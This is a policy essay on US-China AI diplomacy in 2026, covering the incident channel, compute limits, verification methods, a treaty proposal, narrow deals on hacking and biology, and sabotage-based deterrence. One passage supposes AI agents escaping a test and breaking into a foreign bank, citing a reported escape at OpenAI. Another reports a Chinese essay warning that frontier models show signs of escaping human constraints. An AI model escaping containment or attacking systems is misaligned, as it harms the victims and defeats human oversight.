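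The two governments were supposed to hold the dialogue again in November, but it is unclear whether they did. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials by early December.

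The incident channel is also unfinished. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said publicly which incidents would count. Nor has anyone said publicly who would answer the phone. The channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in the summer, and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warn that governments could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, provided the company had noticed the escape and the Chinese government believed it. Both sides would also have to use the channel when relations were bad. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call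 from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so the phrase does not refer to any particular rule. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include the phrase.

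Bessent is the source for the agreement on military AI, which he described on television the next day. The same Chinese account does not mention it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. AsiaOne reported that Bessent first said people should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Under the second version, a general could order an attack and leave drones to choose the targets. Xi and President Biden made a more precise commitment in 2024, when both governments announced that people would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

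None of these results limits AI development. Neither government promised to cap its computing power, delay a model or admit inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the reported agenda is tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

### What Trump and Xi say they want

Trump has become more willing to talk about safeguards, but not about slowing down. On the day of the White House summit in September, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",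 according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements are consistent if guardrails are precautions that slow American developers very little.

Xi has been more consistent. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported his call at the White House for AI to stay under human control, and he repeated it in Shenzhen. But he did not call for slower development on either occasion, and his government wants AI agents and devices almost everywhere by 2030. A developer could claim that a very powerful model was under human control until people lost control of it.

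Chinese official writing on the danger has become much more direct. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post. The essay is not a negotiating position, and warning about frontier models is convenient for China because it is behind. But the essay suggests that Chinese officials can now discuss loss of control openly, and a shared belief in the danger would do more than anything else to make a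 joint pause attractive.

### What a limit would measure

Two governments can't check a promise to "slow down" unless they agree on something to count. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of calculations that go into a model, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can estimate it from

chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run laboratory might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, about 29,000 H100s would need 100 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier-model law. Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could do it in about 36 days if all its operating buildings could work together.

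A fixed limit on training compute would become outdated quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance in two years with an eighth of the compute. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would reopen the argument about who was giving up more.

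Training compute is also an incomplete measure of progress. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating text, similar to when they serve customers. An agreement that counted only the compute used in the first stage of training would not limit this later stage.

Alternatively, the two governments could limit what models can do, for example by banning models that score above a certain level on hacking tests. This would more directly address what people fear, but each government would have to let foreigners test its unreleased models, and testers can detect an ability only after the developer has created it.

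### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

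This table shows roughly how far each method can go now.

| Method | What it can do today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Find large data centres and estimate their size | Can't show what the chips are computing |
| Chip registers | Build on the sales records of a few manufacturers | No shared register, and smuggled chips are missing |
| Visits by inspectors | Count chips and read power meters | Need permission and may expose secrets |
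| Devices that record computing | Work in early or partial forms | Unproven against a government that wants to cheat |
| Reports from insiders | Reveal projects that no machine detects | Dangerous for the insider, especially in China |

Power monitoring can help detect violations, but it can't prove compliance. At Horinger's ratio of electricity to chips, a cluster of Ascend chips equivalent to 29,000 H100s would use about 70 megawatts. That is too much to hide from a grid operator, but an aluminium smelter can use several times as much, so power use alone would not identify the site as a data centre. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger alone is so uncertain that a violation of this size could fall within its margin of error.

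A register lets inspectors check a small sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the registered chips are missing from their declared sites, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, so the count has to start at the factory. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles set a precedent by stationing American inspectors beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check what left the plants.

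Inspectors would need to know how the chips are being used as well as where they are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training run, including the data, the code and saved versions of the weights. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints, match them to the record and rerun short stretches of training to check that they produce the same weights. A secret training run would leave fingerprints that match no declared run.

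Companies would hate handing over that record because it contains their most valuable secrets. The inspectors might have to rerun the training inside a sealed facility that both governments trusted, and nobody has built one. Chinese officials also distrust American chips that transmit data about their users. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip.

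Today's tools are therefore good enough for a fairly loose agreement, such as one requiring both countries to declare their largest data centres, but probably not for a tight limit on training.

#### Why separate chip supplies make it harder

A shared supply chain would be far easier to monitor than two separate ones. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so a register of chips could start with a handful of factories outside China. As Chinese laboratories move to Huawei's Ascend chips, the register would depend more on SMIC and Huawei. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants that the United States is trying to hold back, and the plants' managers could reasonably suspect the inspectors of spying.

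Goujon and colleagues' low estimate is that China could make 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027, and their high estimate is about five times that. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would take about 38,000 Ascend 910Cs, even if they worked as efficiently as H100s. That is 3% of the low estimate and less than 1% of the high one, so China could divert enough chips without leaving a noticeable gap in the total.

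Separate chip designs make a joint slowdown harder to verify. A security feature that Nvidia builds into its chips would not work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and neither government would trust a recorder designed by the other side's chipmaker. Devices that monitor the network cables between chips are more promising because they would depend less on the chip itself. For now, inspectors could also count the foreign memory that China needs, but this will stop working if China's own memory makers succeed in replacing it.

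#### What happens after a breach

Both governments would need to detect violations early. A large training run can finish in 100 days, so an annual inspection might uncover a violation only after the developer had trained the model and copied it elsewhere. The other country would then need a response that harmed the violator more than the model benefited it. It could restart its own training, withhold chips or minerals, or impose sanctions.

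The missile treaty is a discouraging precedent for a joint slowdown, because good inspections can show that a country has cheated but can't make it stop. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew after five years of complaints.

### A treaty to halt advanced training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under international monitoring. At the efficiency assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an owner of fewer chips couldn't easily break the ban.

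The treaty would be far stricter than anything the two governments have discussed. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which satellites can't find, so the treaty would depend heavily on a complete chip register and on insiders. It would also make much of the American advantage in compute useless for training, while Chinese factories kept their lead in robots. MIRI argues that nobody benefits from winning a race to something that kills them. If that is right, these drawbacks hardly matter, but both governments have to believe it, and Trump has given no sign in his public statements that he does.

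Before the September summit, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) concluded that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely. American law is another obstacle, since a formal treaty needs the votes of 67 of 100 senators. A president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but a successor could drop it just as easily, and the Chinese government knows this.

A milder limit might ban only training runs much larger than today's in both countries. Inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen huge sites, but the United States would lose its lead. An equal percentage cut in compute would preserve that lead but would be much harder to check, because inspectors would need to know each country's whole stock of chips.

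Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. This would address China's objection that a freeze would keep it in second place. But the United States would have to give up its largest advantage, compute, and chips are hard to take back if the pact fails. Anthropic prefers tighter controls first and safety talks afterwards. The consultant Paul Triolo replies that publicly accusing China of copying and exploiting loopholes will make those talks harder. The United States could reduce its risk by delivering chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, though Chinese buyers have ordered few of the H200s already on offer.

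### Narrow deals on hacking and biology

A deal on misuse by criminals and terrorists would require much less from the two governments. Hospitals in both countries are at risk if anyone can download a tool for attacking them, and neither country would give up its place in the AI race by helping to prevent that. The Carnegie Endowment argues for talks on the grounds that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Tsinghua CISS similarly warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories.

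MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated commitments. The talks would cover cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, but not export controls, access to American models or policy on open-source models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects somewhat more to develop over a year or two, including channels between expert testing bodies and small confidence-building measures on hacking and biology.

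Leaving open models out would make talks easier to start, but it would leave a large part of the problem unaddressed. Criminals can already download Chinese models that are good at hacking and strip out their safeguards. A deal that ignored this would mainly protect people from misuse of closed models, whose developers can already block suspicious customers. China gains influence and customers by releasing models openly, so holding back the most dangerous ones would mean giving up some of both. The two governments could start by requiring developers to test models for hacking and biological abilities before publishing any weights. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so at least one Chinese company has accepted some sacrifice of this kind.

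The two governments may find it easier to cooperate on biological risks. Someone who designs a virus with AI still has to obtain the DNA, and both governments could require the companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. These checks would not require inspections of data centres.

Sceptics object that the Chinese government might use such talks to learn about American models or to win concessions elsewhere. Talks also stop when relations worsen, which is when an incident channel would be most useful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled on the two countries' maritime military talks, which they think show that a narrow, practical dialogue can last. Those talks began in 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Speaker, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume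 until 2024.

These deals best fit both countries' interests and would be worth having, but they would not slow frontier AI development. Better safeguards might even make both governments more comfortable going faster.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would deter both countries from seeking complete dominance in AI, even without a treaty. They expect that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project before it let the rival gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would first spy on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or power supply and,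 as a last resort, bomb the site.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) avoids the problem of trust because each country enforces the limit itself. It also accounts for each side's fear of falling behind. But under MAIM a government threatens to respond to research, rather than to an attack as in nuclear deterrence. It has to decide when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance, and it may have very little warning if an AI system improves itself inside a laboratory.

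In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined rival and warn that it could start a war. In the best-known precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued its nuclear programme. A company that loses a training run can restart from its last saved copy, so a single successful attack might delay it by days or weeks. Bombing a data centre would cause a longer delay, but few presidents would bomb a nuclear power over a training run they only partly understood.

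The threat would also affect the United States more than China. American companies are closest to the frontier, and they concentrate their chips in enormous sites such as Colossus 2, which are easy to find and hard to move. MAIM would therefore mainly let China block American projects, and an American government that believed the threat would be more likely to defend its data centres than to slow down.

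Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making the arrangement more stable with clear rules on escalation, data centres far from cities and, eventually, inspections. But a government that expects sabotage has good reason to split its chips among smaller, hidden and better-protected sites, which inspectors would find hardest to check.
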